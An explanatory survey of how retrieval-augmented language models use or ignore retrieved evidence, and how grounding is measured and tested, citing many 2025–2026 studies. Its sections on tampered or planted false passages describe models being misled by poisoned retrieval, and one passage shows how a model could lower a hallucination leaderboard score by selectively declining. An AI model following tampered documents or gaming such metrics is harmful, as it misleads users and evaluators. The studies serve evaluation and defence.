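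Calculating the weights involved replacing the feed-forward networks in each layer of the model, which process each token separately, with simpler substitutes, and fixing the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes allow the contributions of different tokens to be added up.

The researchers compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three datasets whose questions require several documents. In the graphs of correct answers, information passed through longer chains of tokens and more of the tokens were connected, while a few tokens dominated the graphs of wrong answers.

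Guo and colleagues then mixed supporting passages with irrelevant ones for 667 MuSiQue questions. When the model answered correctly, the question's tokens drew more on one another in the first eight layers. The researchers call this pattern question-constrained evidence grounding, because the question continues to guide how the model uses the passages. When the model answered wrongly, the question's tokens contributed more directly to answer words that also appeared in the passages, a pattern they call surface-aligned evidence grounding.

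Surface alignment could produce a wrong answer to the opera house question. The question asks for a city and mentions the opera house, and passage A contains "Sydney" beside "Opera House". A model that matched only these words would answer "Sydney", which comes from the evidence but doesn't answer the question.

To correct the pattern, the researchers rescaled attention while the model was answering. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among the question's tokens by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In the higher layers, they multiplied the question's influence on the generated words by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of 34 correct answers, with almost no added computation.

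The gain is modest for the size of the test. Chance would produce a difference this large between two separate samples of 667 questions about 6% of the time. Guo and colleagues also tested the change on the same questions where they had found the pattern, and compared it only with the unmodified model. The graphs also can't explain why the model attended to one passage instead of another, because they take the attention weights as given.

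Halving attention to the passages would presumably make override worse. Before choosing a remedy, an operator would therefore need to know whether a model uses the passages too little or too superficially.

### Switching off feed-forward layers

Research suggests that the feed-forward networks contribute to override. Monea and colleagues masked the subject of a question, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restored the model's internal states one token at a time to see which states brought back the original answer. Restoring the feed-forward output at the last token of the subject had a large effect when GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B had answered from their weights, but no single component stood out when they had answered from the paragraph.

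Huang, Liu and colleagues then looked for the layers involved in Llama3-8B-Instruct. A feed-forward network computes

FFN(x) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is the vector that this neuron adds to the output. The researchers calculated the share of neurons with a positive activation in each layer. Between layers 20 and 29, this share was higher for answers that they labelled unfaithful.

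This result is hard to interpret because of how the researchers labelled the answers. They asked the model each question several times without showing it the passage, then labelled the most common answer unfaithful if it contradicted the passage and faithful if it did not. Both groups therefore consist of answers from the model's weights, so the difference in activation may separate wrong answers from right ones rather than show when the model disregards a document.

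Their remedy, ParamMute, sets the feed-forward activations in eight of these layers to zero. The researchers then trained a small add-on module to favour the passages. They tested ParamMute on six datasets, using only questions for which the model's own answer contradicted the passage. The table shows averages over the six, with the first row calculated from the results for each dataset.

| Version of the model | Answers matching the passage | Answers matching the weights |
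|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Layers off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training, layers on | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Switching off the layers helped without any training, which is the best evidence that they contribute to override. After training, switching them off no longer increased the number of answers that matched the passage and only slightly reduced the number that came from the weights. The choice of layers mattered somewhat. With randomly chosen feed-forward layers switched off instead, 67.7% of answers matched the passage.

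The method also damages the model. With the passage in the prompt, switching off the layers raised the perplexity of the correct answer from 7.4 to 46.9. Training then lowered it to 1.6, but only for questions with a passage. Without one, perplexity rose from 28 in the original model to a value too large to report. This damage could be acceptable in a system that always has good documents, but a system that sometimes retrieves nothing useful could no longer fall back on the model's own knowledge.

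### Decoding that favours the evidence

Other methods leave the model unchanged and adjust how it chooses each token. The best known is context-aware decoding. At every step, the model computes the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the passages (p_with) and once without them (p_without). The adjusted probability is proportional to

p_with × (p_with / p_without)^α.

The adjustment further favors tokens that the passages made more likely, and α sets how strongly. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Utzon was born in Aarhus, and the passages shift its probabilities too little to change that answer. With α = 1, the adjustment makes the shift large enough to change it.

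| Answer | Without passages | With passages | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aarhus" | 80% | 55% | 27% |
| "Copenhagen" | 20% | 45% | 73% |

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, use a different comparison. Their second calculation includes the passages and the answer so far but leaves out the question. They combine the two sets of probabilities by

log q = (1 − η) log p_full + η log p_docs + constant,

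where p_full comes from the complete prompt and p_docs from the prompt without the question. The weight η grows when the two disagree and shrinks when the retriever's scores are low. In a biography that the researchers traced, η was 0.66 at a year of birth and 0.08 at the word "was", so the method acted mainly on facts.

They tested both methods with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two columns of results are for Natural Questions.

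| Method | Correct answers | Answers the passages support | Accurate facts in biographies | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 41.2% | 62.1% | 71.2% | 12.5 ms |
| Context-aware decoding | 42.1% | 65.4% | 74.5% | 24.1 ms |
| Grounded Decoding | 47.6% | 74.8% | 84.5% | 25.0 ms |

Both methods roughly double the time per token because the model has to run twice. Grounded Decoding produced a much larger gain for the same extra time, and its biographies were only slightly shorter. The researchers expect it to work less well when the passages describe several people or places, because without the question the model can't identify which one the answer is about. They did not test reliance on the evidence.

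Context-aware decoding did much worse in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) than in Shihab and colleagues' work. With α = 1, it lowered Llama3-8B's score on Natural Questions from 31.6% to 14.8%, even though the passages were correct. The results most likely differ because Shihab and colleagues first tuned the strength of the adjustment on separate questions.

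Much of this loss came from answers ending in the wrong place, because the adjustment applies to every token, including the one that ends the answer. Llama3-8B often continued past the right answer and copied text from the passage, while Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon and wrote "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming". Neither counts as an exact match. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a version meant to avoid such losses at steps where the context adds nothing, and uses the difference between the two sets of probabilities to identify those steps.

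### When the document is false

Tests of these remedies often reward a model for repeating falsehoods. ConFiQA, for example, pairs questions with passages in which researchers have altered facts, and it counts the altered answer as correct. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that on ConFiQA's simplest questions, Qwen3-8B has an F1 score of 72.5 with an ordinary prompt, 90.5 with ParamMute and 95.7 with ProbeRAG, the study's own method. ProbeRAG uses a detector that reads hidden states to find statements that contradict the knowledge in the model's weights, and trains the model to attend more to them. High scores show that the model uses its passages, but also that it would follow a document someone had tampered with.

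An operator wants the model to follow the retrieved passage over what it learned in training if the passage is a new price list and the model has learned last year's prices, but this is dangerous if the passage is a web page that anyone can edit.

Jiang and colleagues first asked four models a set of questions without passages to find out what each model knew. They then gave each model a correct passage for facts it had wrong and a false passage for facts it had right. With ordinary decoding, the models answered correctly 60% to 91% of the time when the passage was correct, but only 1% to 5% of the time when it was false. When a passage gave Lyon as the capital of France, all the models answered "Lyon", although they answered "Paris" without it. So override was rare here, and the models' main weakness was following false passages.

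Methods that favour the evidence could only make this worse, and none of the four that the researchers tested got more than 3.5% of the second group right. Reducing the passage's influence helps when the passage is false but loses the benefit when it is correct. When Llama3-8B ignored the passage, it got 92% of the second group right and 2% of the first. When the passage had three-quarters of the weight, it got 18% of the second group right and 71% of the first.

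Jiang and colleagues therefore vary the balance between the passage and the model's weights from token to token. Their method favours the passage if the model's most likely token has a higher probability with the passage than without it. Otherwise, it moves back towards the weights. This raised accuracy with false passages to between 16% and 33%. With correct passages, it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy by 15.5 points but lowered that of the other three models by 2 to 4 points. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

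A rule that considers only these probabilities cannot solve the problem completely. Swapping Aarhus and Copenhagen in the table gives a case where the model has correctly learned that Utzon was born in Copenhagen, but someone has changed passage B to say Aarhus. The percentages are the same as before, so any rule that picked the passage's answer in the first case will pick it again, this time wrongly. To tell the two cases apart, the system needs other information, such as who wrote the passage, when it last changed and whether independent sources agree with it.

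Context-aware decoding has the same weakness when the cache is corrupted. If the damage makes "Sydney" more likely than it would be without the passages, the adjustment makes it even more likely.

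## How is grounding measured from the answer?

Most tests of grounding compare the finished answer with the retrieved text, which measures faithfulness but not evidence reliance. The judgments of the models that make the comparison often differ from people's and from each other's.

### Eight scores for one answer

Suppose a system answers the opera house question as follows, with citations to passage A (on who designed the building) and passage B (on where Utzon was born):

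"Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House (A). He was born in Copenhagen (A) in 1918 (B) and won the Pritzker Prize in 2003."

All four claims are true, but the passages support only two of them, and one of those two has the wrong citation.

| Claim | Citation | Do the passages support it? | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utzon designed the building | A | Yes | Yes |
| He was born in Copenhagen | A | Yes, in B | No |
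| He was born in 1918 | B | No | No |
| He won the prize in 2003 | None | No | No citation |

The reference answer is "Copenhagen". Common measures give this answer anything from 0% to 100%.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict exact match | The answer is not just "Copenhagen" | 0% |
| Containment exact match | The answer contains "Copenhagen" | 100% |
| F1 (word overlap) | 2 × 1 / (19 + 1) | 10% |
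| Claims supported | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Claims contradicted | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Whole answer supported | At least one claim is not | 0% |
| Citation recall | 1 of 4 claims has a citation that supports it | 25% |
| Citation precision | 1 of 3 citations supports its claim | 33% |

The first three measures compare the answer with the reference and don't use the passages. The other five require a person or an automated system to decide whether a passage supports a claim.

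### Entailment models and trained detectors

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, reads two texts and estimates three probabilities: that the first implies the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither. For long texts, a common method is to compare each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the passages, keep the best match and average the results:

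score = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ P(sⱼ implies cᵢ),

where cᵢ is one of the n sentences in the answer and sⱼ is a sentence in the passages.

Checking an answer against each passage separately can fail on questions that need several passages. "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in Copenhagen" might follow only from two passages together, one naming the architect and the other giving his birthplace, so a faithful answer may get a low score. Joining the passages into one text avoids this problem, but the model checking the answer must then find the relevant sentences in a much longer input.

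An answer can be unfaithful even when nothing contradicts it, and overlooking this is another common mistake. Neither passage supports or contradicts the year 1918. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of machine-written summaries of clinical trials, found that entailment scores could not detect unsupported claims, which it describes as the most serious failure for patients. It recommends using the scores only to screen for broad trends.

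A trained hallucination detector is a model built specifically to recognise unsupported text. The best known is HHEM, from the software company Vectara. It reads the source and the answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is then

summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries written.

A single score for the whole text doesn't show which claim is unsupported. The hallucination rate also depends only on whether each score falls below the cut-off, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the rate but a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't.

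### Language models as judges

A general language model can also judge grounding. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long answer. In its second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge every answer. A judge accepts an answer only if the prompt and document support every claim that needs support. The judges also reject answers too vague to meet the request. The score is the share of answers accepted, averaged over the two judges.

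Under this rule, one unsupported date counts as much as an entirely invented answer. Using two judges is meant to limit the effect of a model's preference for its own writing.

In FaithJudge, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*) also show the judge other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations. The judge can then recognise mistakes that models tend to make when summarising that article. This method would be hard to use on live traffic because it needs human-annotated summaries of every source text.

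### Checking claims and citations

Claim-by-claim scoring first splits the answer into short statements, then checks each one against the passages. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a biomedical counterpart to the older tool RAGChecker, defines two scores for an answer with n claims:

faithfulness = (claims the evidence supports) / n

hallucination rate = (claims the evidence contradicts) / n.

Faithfulness and the hallucination rate need not add up to 100%. In the example, faithfulness is 50% and the hallucination rate is 0%, because the year and the prize are neither supported nor contradicted. Other researchers would count both as hallucinations, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

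Splitting an answer into claims also discards the connections between them. For example, "Utzon won the prize because he designed the opera house" could become two true statements, and the checker would not test whether the design was the reason for the prize.

Citation checks compare each claim only with the passages it cites. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a memory assistant, describes ALCE, a benchmark that requires models to cite the retrieved text and tests whether the citations support the claims. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, GPT-5.5 judges each cited text separately. A claim passes if at least one cited text is enough to support it alone, and a claim without a citation fails.

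This rule is easy to audit, but it has two weaknesses. A claim that needs passages A and B together fails even if it cites both, because neither is sufficient alone. A claim with one good citation and five irrelevant ones passes, so it is useful to also report citation precision, which would expose the irrelevant ones.

### Agreement with people

Tamber and colleagues tested these methods on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries recognised and the share of unfaithful ones caught, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows averages over the four sets. For the three general language models, the last column gives the score from the better of two prompts.

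| Method | Claims checked separately | Whole summary checked at once |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter detector | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Checking claims separately helped only HHEM, possibly because every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims will reject at least one claim in 40% of faithful ten-claim summaries.

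Results were worse on FaithBench, a set of summaries on which detectors had often disagreed. The best existing method reached 68.8%, while FaithJudge reached 84.0% with o3-mini as the judge. It flagged 322 of 396 summaries with serious hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, since the annotators did not always agree.

Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges for FACTS with human ratings of 320 answers, of which people had accepted 252 and rejected 68. They report precision and recall, from which the number of errors can be calculated.

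| Judge | Version of FACTS | Bad answers caught (of 68) | Good answers rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | Second | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch many more bad answers, but when GPT-5 rejected an answer, people agreed only 40% of the time. A judge that accepted every answer would have matched people's verdicts on 79% of them, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising good and bad answers. Both new judges scored about 65, while accepting every answer would score 44.

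Newer detectors can still miss most answers that contain hallucinations. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results from March 2026 on a successor to RAGTruth, a widely used set of human-labeled RAG answers. Vectara's detector was right every time it flagged an answer, but it caught only 26.9% of the answers with hallucinations. A newer method, RT4CHART, caught 71.8%, and 84.5% of its flags were right.

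### Agreement with one another

Methods can also disagree about the same answers. Asad and colleagues scored their RAG answers with three methods: HHEM, an entailment model, and a language-model judge. On RGB, the correlation between HHEM and the entailment model was only 0.44, so each score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. A fault can raise one score and leave the other unchanged or lower it.

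The judge agreed with human labels on 92% of RGB answers and 76% of HotpotQA answers. The 92% comes from 50 labels, so the true rate could plausibly be between 81% and 97%. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 50 answers were faithful. If 45 of them were, a judge that called every answer faithful would have matched the human labels 90% of the time.

An imperfect judge can still detect a difference between two systems. If its mistakes are random, they should produce false improvements about as often as false losses, so they would not explain why Asad and colleagues found far more losses than improvements with 4-bit caches. But a judge can bias the comparison if it systematically misjudges a type of answer that one system gives more often.

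### Refusals

Refusals are hard to score for grounding. "The passages do not give his birthplace" may be exactly the right response, but an entailment model will rarely classify it as implied by the passages. A refusal may also contain no factual claims, in which case its claim-by-claim score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Asad and colleagues saw fewer refusals with 4-bit caches, which raised the entailment score as well as the accuracy score, although the answers were not better grounded. They also attribute part of the judge's lower agreement with people on HotpotQA to refusals. If the judge usually counted refusals as faithful, refusals that turned into unsupported guesses would appear as a loss of faithfulness. This would reflect a real change in behaviour, from refusing to guessing, rather than an answer losing its support.

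Leaderboards differ in how they treat refusals. Vectara excludes them from the hallucination rate and separately reports how often each model answered. FACTS counts an answer that does not address the request as a failure, even if everything in it is true.

Suppose a model summarises 100 articles, 60 easy and 40 hard, and hallucinates in 3 of the easy ones and 12 of the hard ones. Its hallucination rate is 15%. If it declines all the hard articles, the rate falls to 5% by Vectara's method, but the share of successful answers falls from 85% to 57% by the FACTS method. Vectara's published top lists include only models that answered at least 95% of the time. This model could still meet that threshold and lower its rate to 10.5% by declining five articles in which it would have hallucinated.

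Neither rule separates justified refusals from unjustified ones. *REMORA* measures whether refusals are correct as a separate score, alongside the correctness of answers.

### What the leaderboards show

The highest FACTS Grounding score that Cheng and colleagues reported in December 2025 was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, although it was far better at answering from its weights and from web searches. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.2 led by March 2026 with 76.17%.

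Scores from the two versions of FACTS are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%, apparently under the old judges, whereas Cheng and colleagues give 69.9% under the new ones. The change of judges could explain nearly all of this difference, because on the 320 answers with human ratings, the old judges accepted an average of 86%, the new ones accepted 70%, and people accepted 79%. The scores depend heavily on the judges, so they should not be read as the share of answers a person would find faithful.

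Vectara replaced its hallucination test in November 2025 because the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The new version has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000. They are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects including law, medicine and finance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. Hallucinations were more common in long and technical articles.

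Stronger models may add more inferences that the text does not state, but the detector may also misjudge their style of writing, so it would be rash to conclude that they are less faithful. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work for Vectara, compared the company's earlier leaderboard with a ranking of ten models based on human labels. Of the 45 pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the wrong order and FaithJudge put 6. A random ranking would get about 22 wrong. The articles came from FaithBench, which is deliberately difficult, so the leaderboard may do better on ordinary text.

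FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, which covered 30 models in 2025. It includes question answering and business descriptions as well as summaries, so it is closer to RAG than a test of summaries alone. A comparison of judges found little sign of self-preference. As judges, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as the most faithful model, while Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini slightly ahead of itself.

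### Real evidence about the wrong drug

An answer can pass these checks by using real evidence about something else. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) describe medical RAG systems that present the clinical evidence for one drug as evidence for another. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X and the retriever returns a trial of drug Y. The system might answer: "Drug X is a suitable choice. In a clinical trial, relapses fell by 30%." This wrongly implies that the trial tested drug X, but a checker that looks at the second sentence by itself will accept it, because the trial is real and the figure is correct.

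On a controlled benchmark, 13 models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases under the most adversarial conditions. Even models tuned on medical and biomedical text had error rates of up to 86.7%.

To find the cause, Caruzzo and colleagues removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped misattributing evidence, and all the remaining failures were invented claims. Removing this evidence would not make the answers reliable, but it would replace an error that ordinary checks miss with one they are more likely to catch.

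The error also occurs in ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues found it in 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs in a deployed RAG system. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs. New drugs may have less published evidence, which would make the retriever more likely to return a trial of a similar drug.

They propose checking whether each piece of cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Measured against human labels, this check caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. They write that no existing framework does this, but other researchers were working on similar checks. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), published in the same month, compares the names in an answer with the retrieved evidence. This comparison might still miss the error in the example above if the documents mention both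 drugs. *Phantom Merge* (2026), published in October, studies AI agents that choose one item and then describe it with claims that the item's evidence does not support. It reports such errors in four domains, even when the agent completed its task correctly, and presents a method to detect and correct them.

Evidence can also be about the right person or thing but answer a different question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave search agents true evidence for a question close to the one asked. The agents became less accurate and often gave the answer to that other question. An agent asked where Utzon was born might name the city where he died. If the checker is given only the city's name and the passages, it will find the name in the passages and accept the answer.

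Joining separately computed caches could cause the same kind of error, as in the earlier example of the pump recall attributed to the wrong company. A check on names would catch the mistake but would not show that the cache caused it.

### Unsupported for what reason?

If a system answers that Utzon was born in Aarhus, a good checker will mark the answer as unsupported by the passages. It would give the same result whether the cause was bad retrieval, a corrupted cache or a model that did not use sound evidence.

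All of these methods also accept an answer that the model recalled from training, if it matches the documents. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) evaluates a system for searching British clinical guidelines. On 70 questions, the model o4-mini had a faithfulness score of 0.995 with the retrieved guidelines and 0.348 without retrieval. The medical model Meditron3-8B scored 0.430 without retrieval. The scores without retrieval presumably came from recalled facts that agreed with the guidelines.

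*MedRAGChecker* tries to estimate the role of parametric knowledge by rerunning its entailment model without the passages. However, this measures which claims the entailment model accepts without evidence, and the answering model may still have taken those claims from the documents.

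## How can a test tell corrupted evidence from ignored evidence?

A corrupted cache and an ignored one can lead to the same wrong answer from the same documents. To distinguish them, a test can give the model a clean cache of the same text. The answer should improve if corruption caused the error, and stay the same if the model failed to use sound evidence. Most published tests change the documents instead, which measures how much the model relies on the evidence but can't separate the two causes.

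### Removing, replacing and repeating a passage

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) changed one retrieved passage at a time and compared the answers. They gave models five passages for each HotpotQA question and picked one to alter, preferably a supporting passage that the model reported using. They removed that passage, replaced it with one that did not support the answer, or added a second copy of it. The table shows the share of correct answers on 200 questions for Qwen3-8B and 100 for GPT-5.2.

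| Passages | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 69% |
| One removed | 28.5% | 48% |
| One replaced | 27.0% | 49% |
| One duplicated | 58.5% | 67% |

Without any passages, Qwen3-8B answered 22% of questions correctly, so losing one passage removed most of the benefit of retrieval. Many of its answers must have depended on that passage. An answer that stays the same without the passage is harder to interpret, since it may come from the model's weights or from another passage.

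For 51 questions, Jain and Vedam also removed both supporting passages. In seven cases, the answer survived the removal of either passage alone but not of both, so a test that removed one at a time would have wrongly classed both as unused. On average, though, removing both passages lowered the F1 score by 0.493, only 0.046 more than the more damaging single removal.

### Planting a false fact

A planted falsehood is better evidence of where an answer came from, because a model is unlikely to give that particular wrong answer unless it took it from the passage. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems this way, keeping for each system only the questions it had answered correctly without documents. They calculated

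misleading rate = answers that match only the planted answer / questions kept.

The table shows the rates on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the planted answer within the passage.

| Systems | Told to put documents first | Allowed to prefer own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Seven commercial models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

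A high rate shows that a system relies on its documents. A low rate could mean that the model considered the passage and rejected it, or never used it. The test also leaves out every question that the model can't answer without documents, even though retrieval matters most for those questions. The groups are only roughly comparable because different questions were kept for each system.

*RAGStress* puts errors into a whole document collection and measures how often models still choose the right answer. It turns 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects into short articles, with 12 corrupted versions of each, and tests five models on 700 of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 42.3% correctly without documents, 98.6% with clean articles and 27% with false ones. It did worse with false articles than with none, so it must often have followed them against its own knowledge. False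 statements did more harm than mistyped numbers or uninformative filler. Each clean article states the answer to its question, so the benchmark probably exaggerates how much retrieval helps in ordinary use.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) withdraws the supposedly clean baseline of an earlier version of the study, which contained one altered passage because a formula in the software never allowed zero. The new version logged every edit to the three passages that Llama 3.1 8B received for each question.

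| Passages actually altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the altered fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% |

The log mattered because the software often failed to make the edits, succeeding in only 6% of cases when it had to change a number in all three passages. The last two columns differ partly because the model increasingly declined to answer. It also declined every question when it received three irrelevant passages, although it answered 83.7% correctly with no documents. The loss of a correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model relied on the false text. The percentages are rough because the study used only 37 different questions.

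### Why editing documents cannot expose a bad cache

When someone edits a document, the system normally computes new keys and values from the new text. A fault that affects every request, such as rounding, remains after the edit, while a one-off fault, such as a flipped bit, disappears with the old cache. In either case, comparing results before and after the edit doesn't compare a corrupted representation with a clean one of the same text.

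Fasolino's experiment, for example, used a model with weights rounded to 4 bits, so the model's keys and values differed from those of the full-precision model in every run, including the "clean" ones. The results can't show whether this made any difference.

Suppose someone changes Utzon's birthplace in passage B from Copenhagen to Aarhus, and the model still answers "Copenhagen". The model may have ignored the passage, or the cached passage may have been unreadable, leaving the model with only its own knowledge. The software may also have reused the cache of the old text. If the model answers "Aarhus", the cache preserved enough of the passage for the model to name the city, but it may still have lost a date or a connection to passage A.

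### Detectors that read hidden states

Another approach is to look for signs of an ungrounded answer inside the model. Researchers record hidden states while the model processes faithful and hallucinated answers, then train a probe on those states to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They often report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random faithful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

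Access to hidden states does not guarantee better detection. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports an AUC of 0.784 for the best probe of Qwen3-4B on a set of questions about short passages. The same model reached 0.870 when trained to judge the text of the answers.

RAGLens, which Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, first makes the hidden states easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a hidden state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. RAGLens works in four steps:

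1. It converts the hidden state at each answer token, taken from one layer, into features.
2. For each feature k, it keeps the highest activation anywhere in the answer, z̄ₖ = maxₜ zₜ,ₖ.
3. It selects the features that carry the most information about whether an answer is hallucinated.
4. It passes each selected feature through a learned curve fⱼ and adds the results to a constant, β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(z̄ⱼ), which it converts into a probability.

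Because the result is a sum, a user can see which features raised it and at which words they were active. In tests with two Llama-2 models on two datasets, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for ReDeEP, an earlier method that also uses internal signals.

RAGLens uses the hidden states of the answer, not the cached evidence. Corrupted evidence could change those states, but so could a failure to use uncorrupted evidence, and the detector produces a single score for both. Its training labels marked whether an answer was hallucinated, but not why.

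*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that use a separate observer model, so they work without access to the model that wrote the answer. The observer computes its own representation of the text and never receives the corrupted cache, so it could flag an unsupported answer caused by corruption but could not identify the cause.

### Do these detectors need the documents?

A probe could also score well by recognising what invented answers tend to look like. Magata and Shimomura tested this in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave models prewritten answers and recorded the internal signals under three conditions: the answer with the question and documents, the answer with only the question, and the answer alone.

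On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe given the question, documents and answer scored 0.97 for area under the precision–recall curve. Guessing scores about the proportion of answers that are hallucinated, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the probe's improvement over that baseline. For example, if half of the answers had been hallucinated, guessing would have scored about 0.50, and the probe would have scored about 0.88 without the question or any document.

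The audit's first control shuffled the labels. If the probe still performed well, the set-up was flawed. The second control replaced the natural wording of the answers with hashes, which are meaningless codes. Both controls indicated that the signal came from the words of the answers and not from a simple leak.

How well a probe can identify wrong answers from the answer text alone depends on how researchers produce those answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, the answer alone was almost as informative as the full prompt. It was much less informative on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers. The documents did add some information on PHANTOM, so that probe had some value as a test of grounding, but a detector that depends mostly on wording could miss a fluent answer generated from a corrupted cache.

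Xiong and colleagues have some evidence that RAGLens responds to documents. Changing the context changed the activity of its features, and altering those features affected how faithful the model's output was. Running RAGLens on the answers alone would show how much of its accuracy depends on the context.

A probe that runs before the model answers might be more useful for finding corruption. *SIRIN* includes one that predicts whether a passage contains the answer to a question, with an AUC of 0.879. Although this use is untested, an operator could run such a probe on a suspect cache and a clean cache of the same prompt. If the probe predicted that only the clean cache contained the answer, the suspect cache would probably have lost evidence.

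### Replacing part of the cache

Researchers can test a representation directly by copying cached numbers from one run into another. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used this method to find where a model stores intermediate results while it processes meaningless filler tokens. In a task with two facts, copying the cache at all the filler positions from another run moved the other run's answer up 70 places in the model's ranking of possible answers. Copying only the 12 positions where the researchers could often decode the first fact moved it up 65 places, and copying only the other 41 moved it up 12.

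The last comparison shows that the effect came mainly from the contents of those 12 positions, rather than from disturbing the cache. A test of retrieved evidence needs the same control. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) comes close to such a test. It replaced the answer in a retrieved context, then restored internal values from the original run at selected tokens, six layers at a time, and measured the effect on the output.

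In SAFE-KV, Zhang copied clean cache entries back into caches joined from 19 separately processed documents, only one of which held the answer. The table shows how often the model then gave the same answer as with full prefill.

| Entries copied from the clean cache | Evidence document first | Evidence document last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 84% |
| Evidence document only | 42% | 98% |
| Evidence document and everything after it | 100% | 98% |
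| A random document and everything after it | 96% | 98% |

When the evidence came first, restoring it alone had no effect because its cache was already correct and the damage was in the later documents' caches. So the cache may still be at fault even if restoring the evidence doesn't recover the answer. A control is needed because, in the last row, restoring from a random document worked almost as well as restoring from the evidence.

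In *ATTUNER*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate damage to the stored content from errors in how the model reads it. They also used separately computed caches, but kept the cached values and replaced the attention weights with those from a full prefill. On MuSiQue, exact-match accuracy rose from 34.8% to 47.9%, compared with 47.8% for full prefill. The cached values were therefore good enough, and the model had been attending to the wrong places.

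They conclude that the cached representations are faithful and that the fault is in how the model computes attention. This experiment alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because attention weights depend on both the cached keys and the queries, and the replacement weights were computed from clean versions of both. Their second result supports it better. They trained small changes to the queries, left the cache unchanged, and report about the same quality as full prefill, so the keys must have kept most of what the model needed.

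Corrupted and ignored evidence are not always separate failures, since a corrupted cache may cause a model to overlook a passage. An operator fixing the system needs to know whether a clean cache would have produced a different answer.

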